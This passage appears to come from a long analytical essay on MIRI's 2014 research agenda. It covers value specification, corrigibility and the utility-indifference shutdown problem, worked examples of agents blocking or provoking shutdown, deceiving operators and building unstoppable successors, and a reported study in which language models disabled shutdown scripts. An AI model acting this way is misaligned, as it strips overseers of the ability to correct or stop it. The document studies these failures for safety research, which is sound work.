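3. Rank the predicted futures by how much diamond they contain, and carry out the plan that leads to the most.

Suppose one plan would produce 1,000 tonnes of diamond and another 10 tonnes. The program could easily rank the plans if it had these two numbers, but it has no way to get them. Brute force, which was enough for computer vision, does not help here. The program can use its hypotheses to predict the next camera image, but they contain nothing labelled "carbon atom", so it cannot calculate how much diamond there is in the futures they describe.

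The programmers could instead have a supervisor press a reward button whenever the machine seems to help make diamond. They can find the button's signal in any hypothesis, because it is one of the machine's inputs. But the machine might then seize the button, just as the vision program might break open its box. Soares concluded that the machine needs a world model it can inspect.

Even that is not enough if the model's ontology, the basic kinds of thing it contains, changes. In *The Value Learning Problem*, which MIRI released that January as the last of six reports supporting the agenda, Soares (2015) imagines programmers who think of the world as made of atoms. They write a tool that finds the atoms in the machine's first world model and counts the carbon atoms with the right bonds. Then the machine discovers nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, but no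 atoms as basic objects, so the tool finds no carbon.

The machine does not stop working. Suppose it gives the new physics a probability of 0.999999 and the old physics 0.000001. It can build diamond presses, which would make 1,000 tonnes under the new physics and 1 tonne under the old. Or it can hunt for indivisible carbon atoms, which would yield nothing under the new physics and 2 tonnes under the old. The tool counts everything under the new physics as zero, so the expected scores are

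presses: 0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × 1 = 0.000001

hunt: 0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × 2 = 0.000002

The machine has become better at physics and nobody has changed its goal, but it abandons the presses and spends its resources looking for something that almost certainly does not exist.

The machine ought to work out that nuclei with six protons are the carbon atoms its makers had in mind. This is the problem of *ontology identification*, or finding what a goal refers to in the agent's world model. People seem to manage it by starting at a middle level, with things like rocks and other people, and adding atoms and quantum fields later. Soares did not know how to turn that into an algorithm. He suggested that a machine with a better world model might use it to reinterpret the labels on its training examples, but he thought formalising this would require new ideas.

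Sotala expected real agents to switch between rough and detailed models, and thought this would give their designers a different version of the problem. They would have to make sure that the right arrangement of particles in the detailed model matched "carbon atom" in the rougher one. Cannell thought diamond was a much harder goal than it looked, because "diamond" is a pattern in a human mind. Programmers would have to transfer much of their own understanding of the world to the machine, and once they had done that, they might as well give it a better goal.

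### Learning what people want

Human wishes are harder to define than diamond. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a superintelligent system that tries to cure cancer by stealing resources, building robotic laboratories at the expense of the natural world and kidnapping test subjects. Its makers wanted a cure "without doing anything bad", but they failed to include that condition in the goal because it depends on culture and shared knowledge.

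Soares and Fallenstein accept that a smart enough system would understand what its designers meant. They compare it to people who learn that sex is pleasant because it led their ancestors to reproduce, but who do not conclude that contraceptives are wrong. These people understand the process that produced them without adopting its "purpose". A machine could likewise know what its designers intended and still pursue the goal they actually gave it. Designers therefore have to build it to pursue their intentions as well as understand them.

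Soares uses a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard to show how a simple goal can go wrong. Hibbard suggested training a program to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, then building an intelligent machine to produce as much of this recognised happiness as possible. Soares expected the machine to make vast numbers of tiny animatronic figures, because its score would depend on how many human-shaped things look happy, not on their size or whether they feel anything. A tonne of material could make about 14 bodies of 70 kilograms or a million figures of one gram. Hibbard later acknowledged the mistake.

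The computer scientist Stuart Russell had observed that when a goal depends on only some of the variables in a situation, a system that optimises it will often push the others to extreme values. Banning each bad result in turn does not help much. If the programmers rule out figures, the machine may drug people, and if they rule out drugs, it may stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains directly.

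A system trained on the agenda's examples of happy and suffering people could learn to value tiny, lifeless figures that look happy, because everything that looks happy in real scenes is also human-sized, alive and conscious. The rules "happy people are good" and "happy-looking human shapes are good" fit the examples equally well, and the second may be simpler. More scenes of the same kind would not help, because the rules differ only in cases nobody thought to include. Tests would probably leave out those cases too, since the same people choose them.

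The agenda's remedy is *ambiguity identification*, in which the system notices such gaps and asks its operators about them. But it is hard to know which gaps matter. Soares imagines a system that asks about wind patterns in its first week and differences in elevation in its second. The programmers stop paying attention long before it asks whether the happy-looking things need brains.

A system with a good model of its operators could guess that they care more about brains than about the breeze. In *operator modelling*, the system works out what its operators want and acts on that. Inverse reinforcement learning is one way to begin, but existing versions described a person's goals in terms of what the person observes. Soares gives an example in which that fails. An operator has a friend who must go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere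 dangerous and use what it saves to improve the operator's life. If it reports that the friend is safe either way, and the operator believes it, everything the operator observes is better in the second case.

The system might also change its operators' preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. Its makers cannot simply forbid it to influence the operators, because every question it asks them has some influence. A similar problem comes up if the operators do not know what they want and ask the system to work out what they would decide after more thought. A powerful search for arguments that would persuade them might find one that causes a psychotic breakdown. Soares thought operator modelling would be critical in the long run, but he saw little that researchers could do about it immediately.

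### The shutdown problem

If nobody can be sure of choosing the right goal the first time, people need to be able to correct it later. This part of the agenda assumes that they will still be working on the system after they start it, which fits awkwardly with the single-system premise. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015; first released by MIRI in October 2014) says that a corrigible agent should tolerate or help with correction, avoid deceiving its programmers, repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and build only successors that people can also correct.

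An agent that learns its values will not necessarily behave this way. If it currently values animatronics and can see that more training would change that, it has a reason to remove the part of itself that learns. Soares and colleagues also reject adding penalties for deception, because the agent would still want to mislead people and would search for ways the penalty did not cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to compete with the heating coil.

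To make the problem precise, they studied an agent with a shutdown button. They wanted a utility function that would lead the agent to

1. shut down if somebody presses the button
2. do nothing to prevent a press
3. do nothing to bring one about
4. build only successors that also obey the button
5. otherwise pursue its normal goal.

Suppose the agent expects a value of 10 if it continues and 4 if it shuts down. If the programmers are about to press the shutdown button, it gains 6 by blocking them. If there is only a 50% chance that they will, it expects 7 without interfering, so it still gains 3 by making sure they don't. Making shutdown more attractive can create the opposite problem. If shutting down is worth 14, the agent gains 4 by getting someone to press the button, and it might do something harmful to make that happen.

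Armstrong's *utility indifference* method removes both incentives by adding a compensating term to the value of shutting down. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the term is

f = (expected value if nobody presses) − (expected value if somebody does)

Here the term f is 10 − 4 = 6, so the agent gets 4 + 6 = 10 if it shuts down and 10 if it continues. It therefore has no incentive to change the chance of a button press. The term must change with the value of continuing, so if the agent wins a lottery and continuing becomes worth 100, f must rise to 96. After a press, the agent can no longer affect f, so the best it can do is shut down properly.

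The method meets the first condition but fails on successors. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy building machinery, and making the machines stop on command takes extra work, which lowers the outcome's value by 0.1. If the machines failed to stop during a shutdown, the result would be a disaster with a value of −1,000.

| Software | Value of continuing | Value of shutting down | Compensation | Total after a press |
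|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines stop on command | 9.9 | 4 | 5.9 | 9.9 |
| Machines do not stop | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent chooses the machines that do not stop, because the compensation offsets its loss from the disaster. Soares and colleagues prove that it would do this no matter how small the saving or how large the harm.

They illustrate another fault with a coin toss. The agent gets 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. But the agent could build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the expected value given no press would be 10, and the compensation would raise the value of a press to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, although the arm doesn't affect the coin. An agent that cannot reach its own button might commit itself to behaving destructively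 after bad luck, so that people press the button.

Both faults arise because, until somebody presses the button, the agent behaves exactly as if nobody ever will. Soares and colleagues thought that better counterfactual reasoning might fix the coin case, which resembles the mistakes of evidential decision theory. The problem with successors seemed harder, because compensating the agent for whatever it loses in a shutdown is central to the method. It is also unclear how many resources an agent should devote to keeping itself correctable. If this took priority over everything else, the agent might waste valuable resources repeatedly checking its shutdown system.

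Designers also have to define "shut down". An agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people nearby if it immediately stopped controlling its machines. If it first had to dismantle what it had built, parts of the agent would have to keep running for hours or days.

### Later work on correction

Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article on a reference website where Yudkowsky explained many of these ideas, describes later attempts. One has the agent act as if the chance of a press were always 25%, so that it sees no point in trying to change it. But if an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth, the agent commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits, and then acts as if this had cut the risk to 25%. Chris Olah and Taylor tried to prevent such tricks with Pearl's method of cutting causal links. Arbital reports a suspicion that the resulting agent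 would misjudge the world, because it would ignore a real connection between the button and the asteroid.

In 2017 Dewey noted that value specification and corrigibility had drawn more interest from AI researchers than the rest of the agenda. One likely reason is that researchers could study versions of these problems in existing learning systems. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong, for example, asked whether a reinforcement learner that people sometimes interrupt will learn to avoid interruption. The answer depends on the learning method. Suppose a robot can walk down a corridor to a reward of 10, but people stop it half the time, and another route gives a reward of 7. Q-learning, a standard method, values the corridor by the best action the robot could take next, so the value stays at 10. Another method, Sarsa, uses what actually happens next, so the value falls to 5 and the robot starts to avoid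 the corridor. Orseau and Armstrong found a simple change to Sarsa that prevents this. Their result is useful for real systems, but it assumes an agent that cannot rewrite itself, so it doesn't address the problem of successors.

Instead of making the agent indifferent to shutdown, Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, proposes giving it the goal of being shut down. If it escaped human control and reached its own off-button, it would press the button and do no further harm. This deliberately creates the incentive that Soares and colleagues had warned about, since the AI might manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein argues that this danger is less serious than they thought.

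In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi gives an agent five scores in a strict order of priority. Deferring to people and keeping the switch working come above doing the task. In the building example, such an agent would not give up control of the machines to save 0.1. Nayebi proves guarantees for agents that act over many steps and create other agents, the cases where utility indifference failed. These guarantees depend on somebody supplying accurate enough scores for things like deference and truthfulness, so part of the problem of specifying goals remains.

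### Do language models weaken the worry?

Language models answer questions about what people want far better than any system could in 2014, and companies train them partly on people's ratings of their answers. Barnett (2023) concluded in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that MIRI's researchers should now think alignment is easier than they had thought.

Barnett's argument was about a step between understanding human values and caring about them: producing a function that people can consult to find out how good any outcome is. He did not claim that MIRI had expected AI to misunderstand people, or that OpenAI's model GPT-4 cared about human values. A machine might understand values and still lie or stay silent, and then people would have no such function. But GPT-4 gave sensible answers to moral questions, and Barnett expected later models to judge outcomes about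 as reliably as an ordinary person. He quoted MIRI's earlier statements that producing such a function was hard. In a 2017 talk, for example, Soares had called it "pretty realistic" that Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom floods the room when he tells it to fill a cauldron.

Soares replied that he had never thought it would be hard for an AI to understand ethics. He thought the hard part of specifying values was finding concepts that would still be good when a superintelligence pursued them as far as it could. He did not think people could find such concepts directly, so a model does not show that it can by answering moral dilemmas as well as a person. He thought it much more promising to point the AI at what careful people would conclude, and said that most of the alignment problem was getting an AI to pursue any chosen target at all.

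The early texts give both sides some support. The contraceptives example, which Soares and Fallenstein kept in the revised agenda, distinguishes understanding a goal from pursuing it. In 2013 Yudkowsky expected goals to be only about 10% of the work. But Soares wrote in 2015 that extracting preferences safely from a model of a person was "no easy task", and that it might not be obvious to a system that brains matter more than mountains. People can now learn from a language model that brains matter more, and that carbon nuclei have six protons. That removes some of the difficulty, but designers would still have to connect a diamond-maximising machine's goal to that knowledge.

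It also matters when AI learns to understand language. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. If that were right, an AI that understood people well enough to help specify goals would arrive at almost the same time as one too dangerous to ask for help. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such good language abilities so early, and called this an update to some of their models of AI. Because these abilities came early, people have a chance to use them in alignment work, which the agenda did not plan for.

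Barnett's proposal is weaker if a powerful system optimises against the model's judgments, because the animatronics problem can then recur even with a much better judge. Suppose a model judges 99.9% of plans correctly. If people ask it about one plan a day, it makes a mistake about once every three years. If a machine searches through a million plans for the one the model rates highest, the model will misjudge about 1,000 of them, and the top-rated plan could easily be one of those.

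A year later Barnett restated his point in terms of behaviour. He wrote that around 2015, people who worried about AI safety often imagined a system that followed a badly stated goal to its literal extreme, whereas language models usually do what the user meant. This behaviour is better evidence than good answers to moral questions because it concerns what the models do, but the evidence comes mostly from tasks that people can check. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Learning Theory* still treats the gap between training and later behaviour as an open problem, since a model can do well by the training measure and act unsafely in a different setting.

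Shutdown is one such setting. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave models simple problems to solve on a computer that was due to shut down before they finished. Several leading models sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism, even when explicitly told not to interfere with it. In some conditions, a model did so in up to 97% of runs. The rate changed a good deal with the wording and placement of the instruction, so the experiment is weak evidence of any lasting wish to survive. The behavior is closer to the example with 10 and 4, because the models had a task to finish and the shutdown would have stopped them.

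## How far the agenda's text relies on one self-improving system

Research on shutdown buttons assumes that people will find mistakes in a system after they have started it. The single-system premise, most of which Yudkowsky had argued for in 2013, leaves little room for that. Soares and Fallenstein never state the whole premise, either in 2014 or in the revision, but they do rely on parts of it. The premise combines four claims:

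- *Self-improvement.* An AI system will improve itself, or build better systems, until the result is superintelligent.
- *One winner.* A single system will settle the outcome for everyone.
- *No correction.* At some point, people will lose the ability to correct the system.
- *Right before launch.* The system's makers must get its design right before they start it.

Some of these claims could be true while others are false. A company might train a superintelligent system directly, without self-improvement, and still be unable to correct it. Or twenty systems might improve themselves at about the same pace while people kept correcting all of them.

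### Four claims in four texts

The table shows the status of each claim in the two versions of the agenda, in Soares's 2015 post on MIRI's approach, and in his 2017 comments on an essay by Dewey.

| Claim | Agenda, 2014 | Revised agenda | Soares, 2015 | Soares, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Stated as likely | Stated as likely | Implied in a footnote | Omitted |
| One winner | Implied at most | Implied at most | Omitted | Omitted |
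| No correction | Stated as a danger | Stated as a danger | Implied | Implied |
| Right before launch | Stated for some parts, denied for the whole | Stated for some parts, denied for the whole | Stated as a need for high confidence | Denied |

In both versions of the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein say only that superintelligence is likely to come from a less capable system that improves itself or builds a better one. They also cite Good's feedback loop and Bostrom's view that an intelligence explosion is especially likely if the system can acquire more hardware, improve its software or design new hardware. They do not say how long any of this would take. In 2015 Soares wrote in a footnote that people could expect to leave many of the technical problems of designing intelligent machines to those machines, but he did not discuss machines that rewrite themselves. His 2017 comments do not mention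 self-improvement.

The claim that one system will win is the hardest to find in the agenda. Soares and Fallenstein usually write about "a superintelligent system" in the singular, but an engineer can write about the safety of a bridge without expecting it to be the only one. They come closer when they warn that operators with total control over a superintelligent system would have unprecedented power, though they don't say whether that system would have rivals. Elsewhere they assume that there are several actors. They worry about teams that cut corners, and they want agents to choose well when others are trying to predict them. In MIRI's 2015 post, Soares described the task as partly "a global coordination problem". None of this rules out an eventual winner, so he and Fallenstein don't deny the claim, but they don't base any argument on it.

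Soares and Fallenstein are more explicit about correction. People can correct a modern AI system by shutting it down and changing its code. But a system on its way to superintelligence could get new hardware, alter its own software and create other agents, which would leave its programmers with "only dubious control". They think this is especially likely if the system has incentives to resist. They present loss of control as the default outcome, which they want corrigibility research to prevent.

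Soares and Fallenstein hold that only part of the design must be right before launch. In 2014 they wrote that people can create an aligned superintelligence without specifying one from scratch, because smarter-than-human systems may do much of the work. But someone has to get right whatever makes those systems trustworthy. Others at MIRI sometimes made a stronger claim. In March 2015, Muehlhauser told general readers that the agenda's problems "must be solved" before anyone can build reliably aligned systems, whereas Soares and Fallenstein claim only that the research will make this easier.

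### The original agent's reasoning

The agenda comes closest to the single-system premise in one sentence of its part on Vingean reflection. Soares and Fallenstein write that if a system will reach superintelligence by modifying itself, its impact "depends entirely upon the correctness of the original agent's reasoning" about those modifications.

Because of the "if", the sentence does not apply to a system that people train directly or improve from outside. It also depends on the unstated assumption that nobody can correct the system once it has begun to modify itself. If people could stop and repair it after its third modification, its impact would depend partly on them. But the sentence doesn't require a single winning system. If twenty systems modified themselves, the impact of each would depend on its own original reasoning.

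The word "entirely" should not be taken literally either, because Soares and Fallenstein also used it in the 2014 agenda's part on goals. There they wrote that the benefit of a reliable, error-tolerant system still "depends entirely" on whether people give it appropriate goals. The two statements are compatible if they mean that a single serious fault can ruin the result even when everything else is right. On that reading, the original agent's reasoning is one of several things that have to be good enough.

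Without the one-winner claim, the need for reliability could be greater or smaller. Suppose each system has an independent 10% chance of a serious flaw. If there is one system, the chance of disaster is 10%. If there are twenty, and any flawed one can do irreparable damage, the chance is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

But if the sound systems can restrain the flawed ones, so that disaster happens only if more than half of the twenty are flawed, the chance of disaster is less than one in a million. The flaws might not be independent, however. If every team lacks the same piece of theory and so makes the same mistake, twenty systems are no safer than one. The argument for theory can therefore hold in a world with many systems, but it then depends on how much damage one system can do and on whether different teams make the same mistakes.

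Both versions of the agenda also call for research on whatever people need to understand "to construct a minimal reliable generally intelligent system". Much would depend on the first trustworthy system, but in the same passage Soares and Fallenstein deny that people must solve the whole problem in advance. People could leave the design of smarter and safer systems to "early smarter-than-human systems" if they could trust those systems' research. That phrase is plural, although the earlier one suggests a plan to build one machine very carefully and let it do the rest. Suppose there are 50 hard questions about designing a superintelligence, and ten of them affect whether an early system's research is trustworthy. People would have to answer those ten themselves, and could then get help with the other 40. Aiming for a minimal system therefore reduces what has to be right at the start, although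 it makes mistakes in that smaller part more serious.

Fallenstein and Soares use stronger language in their supporting paper on Vingean reflection. In the abstract, which MIRI posted in January 2015, they see "every reason to expect" that people will eventually develop human-level machine intelligence. They write that agents able to improve themselves may far surpass people, which makes it "vitally important" that the result of an "intelligence explosion" is aligned. The paper addresses one part of that challenge, making sure that the "initial agent" reasons reliably about its future versions.

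The paper emphasizes the explosion and the first agent more than the agenda does, which is unsurprising for a paper about self-improvement. Its abstract still says that agents "may" surpass people, and it mentions neither a single winner nor a point at which people lose control. MIRI's web page for the agenda by Soares and Fallenstein gives the paper's subtitle with "Self-Modifying Agents" in place of "Self-Improving Agents". The newer phrase covers more cases, because an agent can also change itself for the worse.

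### Mistakes that people expect to make

Soares and Fallenstein call mistakes in the first version of the system inevitable, and they devote one of the agenda's three parts, and three of its 15 open problems, to tolerating them. This is the best evidence against a strict reading of the agenda, because they would have little reason to do so if they thought everything had to be perfect at launch.

A simple formula shows how the two kinds of research fit together. Let f be the chance that a system has a serious flaw when its makers start it, and c the chance that people find and fix such a flaw before it does great harm. The risk of catastrophe is then

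f × (1 − c)

If f is 10% and people can never correct the system, the risk is 10%. If they catch nine flaws out of ten, it falls to 1%. Without any correction, they would have to reduce f to 1% to get the same result. Research on reliable design lowers f, and research on error tolerance raises c. Someone certain that c will always be 0 has no reason to study error tolerance, while someone who expects c to stay near 100% has little need for theory. The agenda makes most sense for people who expect c to be low by default but think research can raise it.

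A defender of the strict reading could reply that people do all the correcting in the laboratory. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein asked how an agent would cooperate as its programmers improved its design, and they wanted agents that people could modify "during the development process". A team might correct one system a hundred times, then let it act alone and never correct it again. The careful project that Yudkowsky described in 2013 worked much like this. Soares and Fallenstein also ask for assurance "before trusting a system to attain superintelligence", which is later than when the system is first switched on.

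This reply explains only some of the evidence. Soares and Fallenstein also wanted systems to accept correction "even if they have the ability to prevent or avoid" it. A system with that ability is already very powerful, so they hoped people could keep correcting it well after the early stages of development.

Soares and Fallenstein also write that their research will be useful whether smarter-than-human systems arrive in ten years or in a hundred. This shows that the agenda does not depend on AI arriving soon, but it does not affect the single-system premise, because when such systems first appear is a separate question from how fast they improve afterwards. Somebody could expect to wait a century for the first one and still expect it to become superintelligent within a week.

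Soares's 2015 post is more informative because he says MIRI makes no strong claims about exactly how quickly AI systems will attain superintelligence. Yet he also wants "an unusually high level of confidence" in a superintelligent agent's safety before online testing begins, and says trial and error alone will not be enough. If "online" means running in contact with the real world, this is a demanding standard, since most engineers test a product to become confident in it. Soares supports the standard with the example of the circuit that became a radio, not with an argument about self-improvement or a single winner. A search can surprise its designers in that way even if the system never changes its own code.

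One commenter on the post, eli_sennesh, imagined how a team could prepare for a system's growth without knowing the right goal in advance. As the agent gained computing power, it would become less certain about what it should value and act more cautiously until people trained it further. A theorem would specify how fast its caution had to increase. For example, if the agent doubled its memory overnight, it might restrict itself to harmless tasks the next morning and ask for more training. Its makers would have to get the rule about caution right before launch, but they could be wrong about much else. eli_sennesh only described what such a theorem might look like, but the description shows how someone can demand guarantees without requiring a perfect design.

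### What the revision changed

The revision weakens several statements that support the single-system premise, but some changes go the other way.

| Subject | 2014 version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Good's feedback loop | In the main text | In a footnote |
| Where mistakes are inevitable | "in the initial version" | "in early AI systems" |
| What people might achieve too early | Enough understanding "to spark an intelligence explosion" | Powerful AI systems, long before the tools to use them safely |
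| What must come first | "the theory" | "certain theoretical insights" |
| Which systems call for caution | Those that can attain or create superintelligence | Those that can exceed human general intelligence, or help to create systems that do |
| When people need the theory | Before they develop a system that can attain or create superintelligence | Well before they make design decisions about smarter-than-human systems |
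| How powerful the systems will be | "a great ability to control the future" | "a dominant ability to determine the future" |

The revision moves the intelligence explosion to a footnote but does not retract it, since the footnote repeats the references to Good and Bostrom almost word for word. However, the case for deciding what to delegate now requires only machines that can do research, not an explosion. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein described the explosion and then concluded that people must "therefore" concentrate on research they cannot safely delegate to machines. In the revision, they support the same policy with a more gradual picture, in which AI programs come to rival people at scientific inference and planning, and people hand over more and more computer science to them.

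The passage about achieving too much too early changes in a similar way. The 2014 text warns that if people learned how to start an intelligence explosion before they understood reasoning well enough to build a reliably aligned system, teams might have incentives to cut corners. The revision warns that people might build powerful systems without the tools to use them safely, and it doesn't mention teams or corner-cutting. This danger is easier to accept because it also applies to systems that never improve themselves.

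"Early AI systems" also fits a wider range of futures than "the initial version". An initial version suggests one system revised many times, while early systems could come from several companies over many years. The change from "the theory" to "certain theoretical insights" reduces how much theory researchers have to finish in time, though Soares and Fallenstein do not list the insights they consider essential. The change from "necessary" to "important" in the copy under the old title had already softened the case for theory.

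Other changes make the claims stronger. "Dominant" is stronger than "great" and brings the agenda closer to the one-winner claim, although Soares and Fallenstein apply it to "autonomous agents" in the plural. They also introduce the phrase "the target AI system", which suggests that the goal is one final system, with earlier systems as forerunners. The revision omits the statement that nobody has to specify an aligned superintelligence from scratch, which was the 2014 text's clearest denial that everything must be right at the start. The deadline for theory also comes earlier, because people make many design decisions before they have a working system.

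The revision keeps the sentence about the original agent's reasoning, including the word "entirely", but corrects an error. The 2014 version had a system "attain self-modification through superintelligence", and the revision puts the two terms in the right order. It drops "entirely" from the sentence about goals, so the effects of a system now "depend" on whether it is pursuing appropriate goals. Soares and Fallenstein also kept the remark about dubious control and the call for a minimal reliable system.

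So the revision relies less on an intelligence explosion than the 2014 text did, but it still predicts self-improvement and still treats the loss of control as a serious danger. MIRI's July 2016 update explains the new title but not the other changes. Those changes show how the published argument developed, but not whether its authors had changed their minds about AI or only wanted to express the same view differently.

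### Dewey's reconstruction and Soares's correction

Dewey wrote his essay for the Effective Altruism Forum in 2017, after he and others at the Open Philanthropy Project had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down the case for highly reliable agent design. Some of their versions were more detailed, but they did not seem to capture MIRI's views well, and the staff did not find them very clear or persuasive. Dewey fell back on a simpler argument, in wording that he and Karnofsky had chosen:

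1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people will be unable to intervene in many plausible systems once these become capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying description of how an AI should reason and make decisions, people will probably make many mistakes in designing one.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to make the system catastrophically misaligned.
4. So people who lack such a description will probably make enough mistakes to cause a catastrophe.

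Dewey took this as a case for understanding AI deeply enough to avoid problems nobody has thought of yet. The argument includes the no-correction claim, and its third step makes it very important that the design is correct at launch. It doesn't mention self-improvement or a single winning system. A system could become "sufficiently capable" because engineers trained a larger network, and the argument would apply equally well to several such systems. The omission is striking after so much discussion with MIRI, although Dewey was summarising other people's reasons and might have left some out.

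He accepted milder forms of some of the steps. He agreed that certain systems would pass a point after which people could not intervene, and that some plausible mistakes would be catastrophic. He gave the research only about a 10% chance of being very helpful, mainly because he doubted that the theory would apply to real systems and thought other research might make it unnecessary.

Soares called the argument "a decent summary" but rewrote its third step. He thought people could easily make mistakes early in the design process that seem small but make the resulting systems extremely difficult to align. He compared these mistakes to the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing the text's length in front. If a programmer has set aside 10 bytes of memory and a user sends 50 characters, a program that doesn't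 check the length copies all 50 and the zero, overwriting the next 41 bytes of memory. Attackers still exploit such errors.

This comparison changes the argument more than Soares's modest wording suggests. Programmers never lost the ability to correct software written in C, and they are still repairing it. The original decision is hard to undo because so much other software depends on it. A mistake can therefore be serious even if no system improves itself, there is no single winner, and people can always intervene. But the comparison supports a milder conclusion than Dewey's third step, because computers remained extremely useful despite all the attacks.

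Soares added that any large piece of software has plenty of trivial flaws, and that an AGI's code need not be free of bugs or "literally proven-safe" to be worth running. He thought a serious flaw would most likely keep the system from working at all, rather than cause a catastrophe. Another likely result was a system whose developers could easily see that it was misaligned and should not be deployed. If a safety-conscious team asked MIRI how its project would probably fail, he would say that the team might never manage to build an AGI, or that it might see that its AGI was misaligned and be unable to find a solution in a reasonable time.

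This contradicts the strict form of the right-before-launch claim, but it does not remove the danger. Suppose that 70% of serious flaws stop a system from working, 25% are obvious before deployment, and 5% stay hidden until it is too late. The most likely failures would then be harmless, but the remaining 5% could still justify years of research. MIRI worried about such hidden flaws, for example a goal that matches the intended one only while the system is weak.

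Soares does not explain how a team that can see its system is misaligned would cause a disaster, when it could leave the system switched off. One possible answer is that a less careful team might deploy a similar system while the first team is still looking for a solution. Soares and Fallenstein had described such competitive pressure in 2014. On this account, at least until one project gets far ahead, the danger comes from having several projects, which is nearly the opposite of the one-winner claim.

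Soares's two statements are in some tension. In 2015 he wanted high confidence, though not proof, before testing began. In 2017 he expected developers to notice most serious problems before deployment, and testing is the usual way to notice them. The statements are consistent if developers begin with weak or carefully restricted versions and need high confidence only before they test a powerful one.

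He placed the greatest danger before launch. In his 2017 comments, he argued that it would be particularly hard to improvise solutions late in development, and that without better theory, designers would have to rely on guesswork in many key decisions. The revised agenda similarly calls for understanding alignment well before making design decisions. In both cases, the worry is that a team will commit to a poor foundation, even if it still has time to change the details.

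### Which topics need which claim

Most of the agenda's topics would still make sense without self-improvement or a single winning system, but the claim about correction matters more to them. The table shows what would happen to each topic if one of the four claims were false and the rest of the argument stayed the same.

| Topic | AI does not improve itself | No single winner | People can always correct the system | The design can be wrong at launch |
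|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic world models | Still needed | Still needed | Less urgent | Less urgent |
| Decision theory | Still needed | More important | Less urgent | Less urgent |
| Logical uncertainty | Mostly still needed | Still needed | Less urgent | Less urgent |
| Vingean reflection | Loses its main purpose | Still needed | Less urgent | Less urgent |
| Corrigibility | Mostly still needed | Still needed | Loses its purpose | More important |
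| Value learning | Still needed | Mostly still needed | Less urgent | Less urgent |

Vingean reflection depends most on self-improvement, since its central case is an agent that judges a smarter successor. But it accounts for only two of the agenda's 15 open problems, and researchers have also found reasons to study it that don't require an intelligence explosion. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of much the same problems, starts from ordinary planning, in which an agent plans to some level of detail and trusts its future self to work out the rest. A delivery robot might choose its route in the morning and decide where to park once it can see the street. It has to trust a later self that knows more than it does, even if its code never changes.

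That makes the question more general, but according to *Embedded Agency*, the results so far apply only to limited kinds of decision-making, such as looking for an acceptable outcome rather than the best one. An agent that builds a separate agent must also give it the right values, a problem it faces less directly when it relies on its own future self.

Demski and colleagues give another reason to study whether safety properties last. A system might remove its safeguards by rewriting itself, but it might also manipulate people into removing them. Suppose a company's software requires a manager's approval for every large payment. A system that could not change its own code might still persuade the manager to drop the rule as a waste of time. The Löbian obstacle has little to do with this case, since the system does not need to prove that its successor is sound. The question of whether safety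 lasts therefore depends less on self-improvement than the mathematics MIRI began with.

Without self-improvement, an agent would no longer need to predict what its own rewritten code will do, but it would still face logical uncertainty about calculations it had no time to finish. An agent that never rewrites itself can also discover nuclear physics, so the diamond-maximising machine's confusion about carbon atoms would remain. The corrigibility problem would remain too, except for the requirement that an agent build correctable successors.

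Decision theory matters more if there are many systems, because an agent is then more likely to meet copies of itself, predictors and blackmailers. One of the questions about goals, how a system should act when its operators are unsure what is right, matters more if a single system determines everyone's future, because an error would then affect everyone. With many systems run by different people, no one group's answer would be final.

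All six topics depend to some extent on the no-correction claim. If people could always stop and repair a system before it did much harm, they could find most errors in its world model, decisions or goals by watching it work. Theory might still save them time, as probability theory does, but nobody would need to finish it first. There would also be no shutdown problem, because people could already switch off any system and change its code, as they could with ordinary software in 2014.

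Corrigibility research would be equally pointless if the no-correction claim were true without exception, because even a better shutdown button would not keep a sufficiently capable system correctable. Soares and Fallenstein need a claim between these extremes, that people lose control of a powerful system unless they have designed it to let them keep control.

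## Objections from reviewers and evidence from later AI systems

Several early critics of the agenda agreed that people could lose control of a powerful AI system, but doubted that a theory of ideal agents would help prevent it. The most thorough criticism came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of advanced AI, which reviewed MIRI's recent research in 2016 before deciding how much to give it.

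### The 2016 review

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Four concerned logical uncertainty, and the fifth was Fallenstein and Kumar's implementation of self-trust in a proof checker. All five belonged to highly reliable agent design, so the review did not cover corrigibility or the specification of goals. MIRI also favoured work by newer staff, because the foundation wanted to know what an extra researcher would contribute.

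The papers' external reviewers were seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Amodei, Steinhardt, Christiano and Chris Olah) also read each written paper. Only Christiano and Dewey reviewed logical induction, because it was still unpublished and confidential.

According to an email from Beckstead reproduced in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016), the outside reviewers and the advisers answered different questions. The reviewers judged the arguments, how new and difficult the results were, and how much the results improved people's understanding of reasoning with limited computation. The advisers judged how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda and how much doing more of this work would reduce the risks from AI. The verdict on safety therefore came mainly from the advisers and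 the foundation's staff.

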